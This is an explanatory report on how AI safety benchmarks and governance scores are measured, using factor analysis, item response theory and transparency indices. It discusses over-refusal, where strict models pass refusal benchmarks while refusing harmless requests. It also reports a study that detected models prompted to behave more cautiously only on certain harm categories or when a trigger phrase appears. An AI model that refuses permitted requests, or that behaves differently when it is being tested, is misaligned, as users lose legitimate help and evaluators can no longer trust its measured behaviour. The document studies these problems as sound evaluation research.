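The traits f₁ and f₂ are properties of the language model, and the loadings λ are properties of the test. The error e covers anything that affects only the score on this test, such as an unusual answer format.

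Suppose two tests depend on one trait, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and every variable has a variance of 1. The trait then accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in the first test, and the two tests should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. In practice the analyst knows only the correlations and searches for the loadings that best reproduce them.

Exploratory factor analysis lets every test load on every trait, and the analyst names each trait afterwards from the tests that load highly on it. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which tests depend on which traits and sets the other loadings to zero, so the data can contradict the theory. Many AI researchers instead use principal component analysis, which condenses the scores into weighted sums. Ryan Kearns points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that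 this method has no error term, so the supposed abilities also reflect the quirks of individual tests.

### Item response models

The most common item response model for AI benchmarks has two parameters per item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The Rasch model described earlier is the special case in which a is the same for every item.

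If a request for a phishing email has a b of 1 and an a of 2, and a refusal counts as correct, a model with an ability of 1 refuses half the time. A model with an ability of 2 refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, and a model with an ability of 0 refuses with probability 0.12. If a were only 0.5, the last two probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, and an evaluator could learn little from one answer about which model was stricter.

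Analysts estimate all these quantities together from a table of which models passed which items. Given the item parameters, the estimate of a model's ability, θ, depends only on the sum of the discrimination values, a, of the items it passed. Suppose Models A and B take the same two items, and A passes only the one with a discrimination of 2 while B passes only the one with 0.5. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent, but A gets the higher ability estimate. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, warns that people can easily misread such differences if nobody states which definition of ability is in use.

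A plain total score is itself a measurement model, as *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) notes, and it assumes that every item contributes equally. But weighting items by how well they discriminate doesn't guarantee validity. If passing most items depended mainly on answer length, the items most sensitive to length would get the largest weights.

With two traits, the formula becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

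where d is the item's overall difficulty. Suppose an item in a safety benchmark has a discrimination of 0.5 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, with d equal to 1. A model that scores 2 on safety and 0 on reasoning passes half the time. A model with the reverse profile passes 88 per cent of the time, so this "safety" item mostly rewards reasoning.

The formula also lets strength in one trait make up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of recognising a person, which someone can do by face or by voice. The formula suits such a task better than one that requires both abilities.

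### Two traits behind sixteen benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies the version with several traits to 100 open-weight language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks are meant to measure general reasoning and ten safety, but Ai2 did not include these labels in the analysis. Ai2 found two dominant traits every time it repeated the analysis, and they matched general reasoning and safety.

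| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning | Strength of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The last column omits the signs because the direction of a latent trait is arbitrary, and in Ai2's figures the safety trait falls as most of the safety scores rise.

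Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 2,000 are harmful requests in disguise and 250 are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal. Scores on the harmless items correlate more with general reasoning, but there are too few of them to change the overall correlation much, so the benchmark still looks like a clean measure of safety. If every item counted equally, a model that refused everything would score 89 per cent. XSTest divides its items evenly between the two purposes, and its total correlates about equally with safety and general reasoning. A mediocre XSTest score could therefore belong to a model that is too compliant or too cautious.

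WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge from the previous section, gives better scores to models that know less, so better reasoners get worse scores. This is reasonable for measuring how much dangerous help a model could give, but it would be a mistake to treat a small, ignorant model's good score as a sign of caution. WMDP scores had no significant correlation with the safety trait. Scores on the bias benchmark BBQ again correlated with reasoning, at 0.85.

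Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlated with the safety trait at 0.84 to 0.91. These mostly test whether models refuse harmful requests, so "refusal" might be a more exact name for the trait.

HarmBench mixes three kinds of request. Standard items ask directly for something harmful, contextual items supply background material to work from, and copyright items ask for protected text such as song lyrics. Ai2 found that the first two kinds are related to safety and the third much less so. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* from different data, the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well statistical models predicted them, using log-loss, a penalty for wrong predictions that grows with their confidence. A statistical model with a trait for each kind of request predicted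 the hidden results better than the best one with a single trait, with a log-loss of 0.258 compared with 0.322.

One result suggests a problem with the fitting. With one trait, the two-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.470, much worse than the Rasch version's 0.330, even though it includes the Rasch version as a special case. Overfitting could explain part of the gap. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the suspect fit, because moving from one trait to three also improved the Rasch version's log-loss, from 0.330 to 0.263.

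The estimated traits for standard and contextual requests correlated 0.785, while the copyright trait correlated only 0.451 and 0.603 with them. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When the copyright items were excluded, modelling standard and contextual requests as separate traits reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The evidence for treating copyright as a separate trait is therefore much stronger than the evidence for separating standard from contextual requests.

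Mixing the three kinds of request can also distort comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single refusal ability, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched models separately within each kind of request, the groups differed on only one. The differences may have come from combining unlike items, although estimating ability separately for each kind could also have hidden real differences between the developers.

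This kind of audit requires models' answers to individual questions, which is one reason why *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for benchmark publishers to release them. With such data, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 per cent of results that Ai2 had withheld, compared with 70 per cent when assuming that a model does as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on withheld questions.

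Ai2 also notes that all 100 models came out by March 2025, so newer ones may behave differently, and that another selection of benchmarks could produce other traits. It warns that someone who knows which safety questions are most informative could remove them and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass.

### Three traits behind eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each language model up to eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete results.

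A one-factor model explained 47 per cent of the variation in abilities but fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Analysts usually want this measure of misfit to be below 0.10. Two factors explained 69 per cent of the variation, and three explained 77 per cent. The three-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95.

Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests, lie at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark, lies at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, and correlates only 0.01 with refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with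 Health-ORSC, a set of health questions, and correlates 0.65 with refusal strictness.

This is good evidence against a single safety trait, but the second and third factors are less certain than the first because each is based on only two benchmarks. One factor groups TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which is an odd pairing because Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests. The other groups AdvBench with Health-ORSC. These are the only two benchmarks in the study scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer, so the scoring method could have produced their factor. Rivera and colleagues say that the factor names summarise the loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs, and that they cannot clearly decide between two and three dimensions.

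An average of the eight scores would be hard to interpret even if only two traits explained them. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and one, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless ones. If a developer makes a model stricter, it might gain 10 points on each of the five and lose 20 on OR-Bench-Hard. With the other two scores unchanged, its average rises by almost 4 points. Whether the model became safer overall depends on how much harmless requests should count, but in an unweighted average their weight depends only on the number of benchmarks of each kind. Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

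Item response models can also show when a score may not reflect normal behaviour. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total looks ordinary. Rivera and colleagues looked for such patterns after using system prompts to make models extra cautious during a HarmBench test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine models, the check caught 90 per cent of runs in which the caution applied to one category of harm, and 97 per cent of runs in which a trigger phrase set it off. It caught only 35 per cent when the caution applied to every item, because the model then resembled an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model with its own earlier ability estimate caught 84 per cent of those runs. Real models that hide their behaviour might be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

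### Safety scores that follow capability

Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmarks, so their analysis can't show whether the truthfulness factor is partly general knowledge. An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), suggests that it might be. The researchers scored 26 chat models on the first principal component of their results on 12 capability benchmarks. This component captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in those results. They then correlated these capability scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, reversed where necessary so that higher meant safer.

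| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A developer could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They do not treat a low correlation between benchmark scores and general capability as proof that a benchmark is good. A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid either, since ETHICS, for example, tests moral knowledge, and more capable models may have more of it. But a high correlation undermines the claim that a higher score came from work on safety.

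The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Ren and colleagues used two metrics to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on the same knowledge test. The root-mean-square calibration error correlated only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score correlated 0.96. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that is right 95 per cent of the time, with confidence always at 95 per cent, scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time, with confidence always at 60 per cent, scores 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first model looks better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated.

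*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found the same dependence in R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, while the share of harmless records a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 also rewards over-warning, since answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of 21 real models.

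Later work supports a narrower version of the 2024 finding. Some safety benchmarks track capability, but in Ai2's analysis the refusal benchmarks had correlations of 0.40 or less with general reasoning. Small samples can also suggest patterns that aren't there. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks. There seemed to be a trade-off between the two, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

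### Separating size from ability

Different skills correlate in a sample that mixes large and small models. Suppose grammar and arithmetic each correlate 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size but are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49, with each other, and a factor model that omits size will represent this correlation as a common trait.

Kearns suspected that earlier studies had made this mistake. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found a "comprehension" factor that correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac reported an "artificial general ability" that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in the scores of 591 models. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 kinds of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Scores on the tasks correlated 0.64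 on average, and 0.48 after he removed the part that size predicted.

An ordinary model with five factors had one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. A curve based on size explained 47 per cent of the differences in this factor. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of the traits:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

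score = loading × ability + error

He also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for their S-shaped rise with model size. In this version, three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. The first covered tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the second covered logical steps and sarcasm, and the third covered tracking several changes in a row. The third factor rose mainly in the largest models.

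Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was a stand-in for model size. But when he transformed the scores and left size out, the three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as when he included it. The transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A trait can also be real and still correlate with size, since larger models may have more of some general ability that raises their scores.

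Adding size did improve one kind of fit. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = 2d − 2 ln L

where d is the number of estimated parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower is better. With transformed scores, AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743 when Kearns added size. Measures of absolute fit got slightly worse, with RMSEA rising from 0.062 to 0.068, but stayed within the usual limits.

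He also tested whether the abilities predict results on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted a predictor to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the held-out task, and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for abilities from principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from one task, putting events in time order. The results support using more than size to predict performance, but they are weak evidence that the structured model predicts better than principal components.

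### What varies among leaderboard models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on all six benchmarks of the same leaderboard. They compared six arrangements of traits and preferred a bifactor model, in which every item depends on one general trait and one trait specific to its benchmark. It predicted withheld answers as well as any of the others (AUC 0.95) and fitted the correlations better than a model with six unrelated traits. A more flexible version fitted the correlations slightly better still, but its AUC was only 0.77, a sign of overfitting.

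They also divided the variation in benchmark scores among its sources:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment and tuning type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

The largest share reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which do not by themselves change the order of models. The contributor, meaning the person or organisation behind a submission, mattered about twice as much as the architecture. Hardy and colleagues warn against attributing this to a person's skill, because the category also includes differences in training data, computing power and documentation.

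After Hardy and colleagues controlled for contributor and tuning, the general trait rose steadily with model size. Most benchmark-specific traits barely rose, with MMLU-Pro's the main exception. This is relevant to Kearns's doubts about a general ability, but the two studies used different tests, as Hardy and colleagues looked across six benchmarks and Kearns looked within one.

Some tuning moved benchmark-specific traits in opposite directions. Models with a chat template (a fixed format for conversation) did better on the trait specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, but worse on the trait specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. An average of the two benchmarks could hide both changes.

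The ranking of models by the general trait correlated 0.86 with the leaderboard ranking. The two rankings differed much more at the very top, and only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent was also in the top 1 per cent on the general trait. Hardy and colleagues attribute this instability to noise, but part of it may reflect differences in real skill. A model that led the leaderboard because it was unusually good at following instructions would drop in a ranking that leaves out specific traits.

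### Objections to latent traits in AI models

Factor analysis can find only traits that the chosen tests measure. Ai2 combined reasoning and safety benchmarks and found one trait for each. Rivera and colleagues used only safety benchmarks and found three. An analyst who used only direct harmful requests might find one and wrongly conclude that safety has a single dimension. Adding ten near-copies of a test can also create a factor for whatever they share, including their format. Agreement between studies is therefore more convincing when their tests and scoring methods differ, as with the separation of copyright items in HarmBench.

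The traits found also depend on which language models are included. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. A trait that separates the models of 2024 may not separate those of 2026.

Models from one family are not independent test-takers. Many leaderboard entries are tuned versions or mixtures of a few base models, and 36 of the 192 models in Rivera and colleagues' study are from Alibaba's Qwen family. A common correction for clustered samples estimates the effective number of independent cases as

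n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is the number per family and ρ is the correlation within families. With 100 models in ten families of ten and a correlation of 0.50, the effective number is about 18. Hardy and colleagues allowed for contributors in part of their analysis, and Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates. An analysis that treats every entry as independent will overstate its precision.

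Item response models add further assumptions, and *Measurement Induced Confounding* lists three for the two-parameter version: the chance of success must rise with ability, one trait must account for the answers, and answers to different items must be unrelated once ability is known. HarmBench appears to violate the second. The third fails if, for example, several questions use the same passage and a model misreads it. Hardy and colleagues found associations between items that the traits did not explain, under every arrangement of traits they tried.

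Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates may be poor. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks have many questions and few models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, using known abilities and item parameters, and compared four methods of recovering them. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that remained practical could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

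Rivera and colleagues saw the problem in real data. They split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68 per cent. The ability estimates also need error margins. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the model pairs on a 12-model leaderboard were statistically distinguishable.

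A stronger objection is that a trait may not exist even if a factor model that includes it fits the scores well. Factor models describe correlations, and scores on two skills may rise together because developers train for both. Borsboom's account of validity would require evidence that differences in the trait cause differences in the answers. Developers could gather some of this evidence by training one copy of a model to refuse more strictly. If the trait is real, the copy's scores should change on tests that load on refusal strictness and stay about the same on the others.

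## What governance and auditability scores measure

Refusal strictness and reasoning are traits of a model that researchers infer from its answers. Governance and auditability scores are mostly based on other evidence and often describe the company behind the model. Model A's 50 for auditability may describe what its developer publishes and which records the developer keeps, whereas its 85 for helpfulness describes what the model writes.

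### What goes into the score

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no criteria. The indicators draw on several kinds of input:

- **Published documents.** One indicator asks whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used in the final training run.
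- **Access for outsiders.** The Index asks whether the developer has a public scheme for giving researchers free use of the model, and whether it discloses its policy on legal action against people who test the model in good faith.
- **Version records.** These include a log of changes and a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without them, an auditor may not know whether the model tested in March is the one customers used in June.
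- **Incident reports.** The Index asks whether the developer discloses major security incidents and cases of misuse.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, lists records, technical documentation and audit trails under "Documentation and Auditability", but not access for outsiders. A system with complete logs that no outsider may read could therefore score well on an auditability rubric based on this list and badly on one that requires outside access.

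An evaluator can find out what a rubric measures by imagining one change at a time. If Model A's developer replaced it with a much worse model but kept the same documents, the helpfulness score would fall and a document-based score would stay the same. If the developer published its test methods, the document-based score would rise even though the model's answers had not changed. If a customer ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the customer would keep the logs, so the developer's score would provide no information about them.

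A buyer therefore needs to know whether Model A's score of 50 applies to the developer, the model or the deployed system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes publishing an "Auditability Card" with each claim about an AI agent to show which records exist. It advises buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain those records.

### The 2025 Transparency Index

A company's score on the Index is the number of indicators it satisfies. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 but above 37 in 2023. IBM scored highest, at 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, at 14 each. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no later edition.

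The fall of 17 points is a poor measure of how much less transparent the industry became, because the Index scored different companies in the two years. The four it scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. For the nine companies in both editions, the published scores give a much smaller fall:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
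| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 |

Even this six-point fall is a difference between scores on two different rubrics. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the other 36 were revised, split or merged. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

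The team also collected evidence differently in 2025. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write them for Anthropic and Mistral. Across all 13 companies, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25. This may be partly because a company that writes its own report can disclose facts no outsider could find, but companies that decline may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on public material, such as whether anyone can download the model. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of six points and the others 3.5, so both explanations are probably partly right.

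Some of the decline in scores reflects a real drop in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

### Checks that suit a checklist

The Index is a formative score, so its indicators need not correlate. It is more useful to check whether the rubric covers the concept, the weights are justified, coders agree, and the documents match practice.

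Coverage depends on both the list of indicators and the search for evidence. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched public sources by hand and also ran an AI agent. The agent found information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on an average of eight. A zero can therefore mean that the company disclosed nothing or that nobody found the disclosure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a proposed rubric for comparing countries' rules, recommends reporting how much of a rubric is based on evidence.

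A point can also be misleading. Under the 2025 rules, a developer can earn one by admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. The developer could earn the point for energy use without the public learning how much energy it used.

Each indicator is worth one point, so the weight of a topic depends on how many indicators it has. Computing power has nine indicators and risks have five. DeepSeek earned four points for computing power and one for risks, while OpenAI earned three points, all for risks. DeepSeek therefore leads by five to three on these two topics, but OpenAI would lead by nine to seven if each risk indicator counted three times as much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a scorecard for model documentation, gives safety evaluation 25 per cent of the total and critical risk 20 per cent. Those weights might suit a safety regulator better than a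 researcher who studies the environmental cost of AI, so a rubric's designer should say who the score is for.

Two members of the Index team scored each company on each indicator independently, and they agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The average score was about 31 before companies replied to their first results, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or 57 per cent, of decisions. Removing chance agreement gives

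(0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.75

out of a possible 1. This is good, but it shows only that people read the same evidence in the same way. The companies' replies then raised the average by 9.7 points, so a company can gain by having staff who are free to answer the team's questions.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgement. Seven reviewers studied evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and graded each company from A to F in six domains, choosing their own weights. The institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how well the reviewers agreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so the evidence here also has gaps.

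The Safety Index also combines scores for models with scores for companies. Its "current harms" domain includes benchmarks of model behaviour alongside watermarking and military use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, scored higher than Meta in that domain (C− against D−) but lower in governance and accountability (F against D+). This reversal, like the one between Models A and B, is not visible in the overall grades of D− for Z.ai and D+ for Meta.

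### Checking documents against practice

A company can earn points on a rubric for a policy it does not follow. Wan and colleagues award a point for disclosing a whistleblower policy. The Future of Life Institute, which also looked at how companies treat people who speak out, considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

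One remedy is to limit the credit a system can earn from documents alone. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) proposes an audit for AI features built into operating systems, in which a control that a company claims to have but nobody can inspect scores no higher than "nominal". Model B's evaluator could apply a similar rule to logs. An outsider would give the system 50 known tasks, and the evaluator would withhold full marks if the log omitted 15 of them.

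Outsiders can look for undisclosed policies even when they can only send a model questions. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, compare a model's answers with those of models from other developers. In one version of their method, a model judge scores every answer for signs such as evasiveness. For question i, the deviation is

dᵢ = score of the audited model − median score of the other models

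and the overall result is the median of dᵢ across all the questions. Suppose a model typically scores 6 out of 7 for evasiveness on questions about its developer, and the others score 2. The deviation is 4, and an auditor could then check whether the developer's published policies explain it. A large deviation does not prove that the developer intended it. The method also misses any undisclosed policy that all the models share.

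### An audit that mixes behaviour with disclosure

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) collected public evidence on ten models, four closed and six with open weights, which anyone can download. They converted the evidence into seven indicators, each scaled from 0 to 1, with higher values better. The indicators are capability, resistance to a single attack (a prompt designed to make the model produce something harmful), resistance to 100 attempts, resistance to sycophancy, privacy, transparency and auditability.

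The last column below is the unweighted mean of the six indicators other than capability, calculated here from the paper's table. Its range, 0.428 to 0.775, matches the one the paper gives for its composite safety score.

| Model | Capability | 100 attempts | Auditability | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (closed) | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.705 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.775 |
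| Gemini 3 (closed) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.687 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.475 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.502 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 (open) | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.610 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.450 |
| Mistral Large 3 (open) | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.547 |
| Phi-4 (open) | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.428 |

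Capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while auditability scores range from 0.33 to 1.00. Llama 4 scores best under repeated attack but ties for the lowest auditability score. On the composite, it ranks below three closed models that did worse under repeated attack.

The closed models average 0.660 on the composite and the open ones 0.496, a difference of 0.164. The same table shows where this difference comes from:

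| Indicator | Closed | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.117 |
| 100 attempts | 0.335 | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Sycophancy | 0.815 | 0.723 | 0.092 |
| Privacy | 0.650 | 0.453 | 0.197 |
| Transparency | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.198 |
| Auditability | 0.668 | 0.330 | 0.338 |

Transparency and auditability contribute (0.198 + 0.338)/6, or 0.089, to the composite difference. This is 54 per cent of the difference, although the two indicators carry only a third of the weight. The mean of the other four indicators still favours the closed models, but only by 0.112. Treating the composite as a measure of safe behaviour would therefore exaggerate the closed models' lead. Leaving out one closed model at a time moves the composite difference between 0.13 and 0.23, but the two governance indicators' share stays between 53 and 57 per cent.

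The numbers in the table are much weaker evidence about the models because they come from tests with different prompts, judges and rules for attackers. GPT-5.3 does better than Llama 4 against a single attack (0.95 versus 0.84) but worse against 100 attempts, and it's impossible to tell from the table whether this is due to the models or the tests. The governance scores come from Ulurmak and Kurban's own rubric.

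Many of the values are also estimates. The main table marks 13 of its 70 cells as estimated, but a second table, on the sources of the evidence, marks 27. Ulurmak and Kurban call the two sets of labels "analytically distinct", which does not help a reader decide how much to trust a particular cell. The second table marks eight models' results for 100 attempts as estimated, including Llama 4's 0.52.

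It also marks auditability as estimated for seven models: Grok 4 and all six open ones. All seven score 0.33, while the three models with reported values score 0.67 or more. The data therefore can't separate poor auditability from a lack of public evidence about it. Ulurmak and Kurban use the table to argue that evaluators should report capability, behaviour and governance separately, not to rank the models. The recalculation supports that advice even if many of the values are wrong.

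### Whether disclosure is evidence of safety

A developer could fully document an unsafe model. The Transparency Index awards a point if a company discloses the level of risk it considers unacceptable, so a company with a very lax limit would earn the same point as one with a strict limit. Published commitments can also change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

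But outsiders can't check claims about behaviour without disclosure. Suppose Model A's developer announces that the model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests. To test this, an outsider needs to know which version the developer tested, what the requests were, how many attempts it allowed and who judged the answers. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and only IBM did so for tests of risk.

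Both positions can be right, because disclosure lets an outsider find bad results as well as good ones. If Model B's developer also claims 99 per cent and publishes its test, an auditor might repeat the test and get 90. Model B would then look worse than Model A, whose 99 nobody could check. A buyer who chose A for that reason would be rewarding its developer for secrecy. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat auditability as a condition for assurance that should be reported alongside measured behaviour but kept separate from it.

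The pattern of scores suggests that companies have reasons for silence other than poor results, although a company with good results does have a reason to publish them. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for information about training data and risks before they buy. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, whatever the quality of their safety work. A better test would be whether companies with higher disclosure scores have fewer failures when outsiders run the same tests on every company's models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* similarly suggests comparing its own scores with enforcement actions, compliance records and incident data.

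Behavioural scores have gaps of their own, so they can't simply settle the matter. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only known, predefined risks. Benchmarks also tend to ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure as

(1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

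Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 per cent of hateful requests and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones on one benchmark. Those kinds made up 0.14 and 5.93 per cent of requests in a collection of real conversations. The formula gives about 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 and about 900 sexual ones. (The paper's table prints 120 for the second figure, which does not follow from its formula.)

### Unequal access changes how many failures people find

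Researchers can alter and inspect the weights of an open model, and can attack it in ways that are impossible through a company's chat service. Closed developers, for their part, may publish results from internal tests that no outsider could run. As Ulurmak and Kurban point out, a longer list of known failures may therefore mean only that a model was easier to test. In the simplest case,

failures found = failures present × share that testers can find

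Suppose Model A has 40 serious failures, but its developer allows so little access that testers find only 4. Model B has 20, and its testers, who have more access, find 12. Model B looks three times as bad although it has half as many failures. Incident reports have the same problem, because a developer that monitors its system closely will have more incidents to report.

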